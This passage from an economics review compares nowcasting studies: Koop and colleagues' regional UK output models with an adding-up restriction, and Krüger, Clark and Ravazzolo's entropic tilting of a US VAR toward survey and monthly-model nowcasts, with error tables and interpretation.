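| Restriction, no regional indicators | 2.11 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Restriction, indicators with VAT | 1.66 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Restriction, indicators without VAT | 1.64 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| No restriction, no regional indicators | 2.10 | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| No restriction, indicators with VAT | 1.98 | 1.17 | 0.74 |
| No restriction, indicators without VAT | 1.99 | 1.15 | 0.72 |

The last three figures in the final column are recalculated, because the study's appendix divides the sum for ten regions by twelve.

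Before the UK figure appears, the regional indicators reduce the restricted model's average error by about a fifth, but they make little difference afterwards. VAT turnover does not improve the nowcasts in either case, although the Office for National Statistics (ONS) uses it to compile regional output. The average errors are the same when Koop and colleagues assume that VAT data are published after one month instead of the actual five, so the délay does not explain the lack of improvement.

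The restriction is most useful once the UK figure is available, when it cuts the average error for the previous quarter from 1.25 to 0.55. As in the productivity study, the models without the restriction also include UK growth, so the comparison is fair in that respect. For the current quarter, the restriction makes no difference without the indicators, but with them it lowers the error by about 17%. This may be because the indicators improve the model's own forecast of UK growth, which the restriction then passes on to the regions.

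Without regional indicators, the restriction raises London's error from 1.11 to 1.21 for the previous quarter and from 1.81 to 3.35 for the current one. For the previous quarter, the error falls in every other region. London's error probably rises because the restriction uses an unweighted average, which gives London a weight of only a twelfth.

Suppose London produced a quarter of UK output and grew one point less than every other region. UK growth would be 0.25 points below growth in the other regions, but the simple average of the 12 regions would be only 0.08 points below. Closing the 0.17-point gap by adjusting London alone would lower its nowcast by two points, even if all 12 nowcasts had been correct. The model does not impose the restriction exactly, which reduces this error, but least squares still assigns most of any gap to the region with the largest errors. Weighting the regions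 by output would remove this source of error.

The current-quarter results depend heavily on the pandemic. The basic model's average RMSFE for 2018 to 2021 is 2.99, compared with 2.11 for the whole period, which implies that those four years account for nearly all of the squared error. None of the RMSFE gains from the indicators is statistically significant at the 10% level, but the CRPS gains for the current quarter are significant in at least ten of the 12 regions. Koop and colleagues had to use revised regional output data because earlier vintages were not available.

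### Tilting a model to an outside nowcast

Krüger, Clark and Ravazzolo (2017), in *Using Entropic Tilting to Combine BVAR Forecasts With External Nowcasts*, study how much a better figure for one quarter improves forecasts of later quarters. They tilt a US model's forecasts to match outside nowcasts of the current quarter. These nowcasts are not official totals, but the model's covariances spread their information to later quarters much as the least-squares rule spreads a total across its parts.

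The model is a quarterly vector autoregression for GDP growth, unemployment, inflation and the three-month Treasury bill rate. One set of outside nowcasts comes from the Survey of Professional Forecasters and another from specialised models that use monthly data. The evaluation covers 100 quarters, from the third quarter of 1988 to the second quarter of 2013. It uses real-time vintages for the main series that are revised, and scores GDP and inflation against the second published estimate.

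The table gives the RMSFE from the 2014 working paper, which may differ from the published figures. Each tilt changes only the mean of one variable's current-quarter forecast.

| | Next quarter: no tilt | Tilt to survey | Tilt to monthly model | Four quarters ahead: no tilt | Tilt to survey | Tilt to monthly model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 2.59 | 2.45 | 2.49 | 2.61 | 2.63 | 2.63 |
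| Unemployment | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 1.15 | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| Inflation | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.02 | 1.18 | 1.15 | 1.20 |
| Treasury bill rate | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 1.59 | 1.47 | 1.43 |

The table leaves out the current quarter because a tilted forecast for that quarter equals the outside nowcast. For later quarters, the gains are largest and last longest for unemployment and the Treasury bill rate, which change slowly. A better figure for GDP growth this quarter slightly improves the forecast for next quarter, but not the forecast for a year later. Part of every gain comes from monthly data that inform the outside nowcasts but not the untilted model.

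Tilting inflation forecasts to the monthly model's nowcasts raises the error at every horizon, although Krüger and colleagues write that tilting improves forecasts two and three quarters ahead in all cases, counting the current quarter as the first. The monthly model's nowcasts had an RMSFE of 0.99, compared with 0.94 for the forecasts they replaced. Before the financial crisis they were slightly better, at 0.86 compared with 0.88, but the tilt still raised the next quarter's error from 1.00 to 1.02. An accurate outside figure can therefore make other forecasts worse if the covariances of the model being tilted are wrong.

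Krüger and colleagues also tilt the variance, using either the survey's errors over the previous 20 quarters or the monthly model's own forecast variance. This barely changes the point forecasts but improves the distributions. For next quarter's Treasury bill rate, adding the monthly model's variance to a tilt that uses only its mean lowers the CRPS from 0.32 to 0.24. At longer horizons, the distributions can become too narrow. Four quarters out, intervals meant to contain the Treasury bill rate 70% of the time contain it only 46% of the time, compared with 54% when the tilt changes only the mean.

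Severe tilts did not seem to harm accuracy in this study. In the fourth quarter of 2008, when the survey forecasts pointed to a far deeper recession than the model's, matching the means and variances of all four variables gave ten of the 5,000 draws 55% of the weight. Drawing more outcomes from the tails made the weights more even but did not improve the CRPS.

The results on persistence and variance should carry over to official totals. A total should help most with parts whose errors are strongly correlated with the discrepancy, and using the total's variance as well as its mean should improve the distributions. The size of the gains does not carry over, because the survey's GDP nowcasts had an RMSFE of 1.6 points, far more than the typical revision to an official figure. Also, the regions of a country must add up to the nation, but later quarters don't have to add up to the current one.
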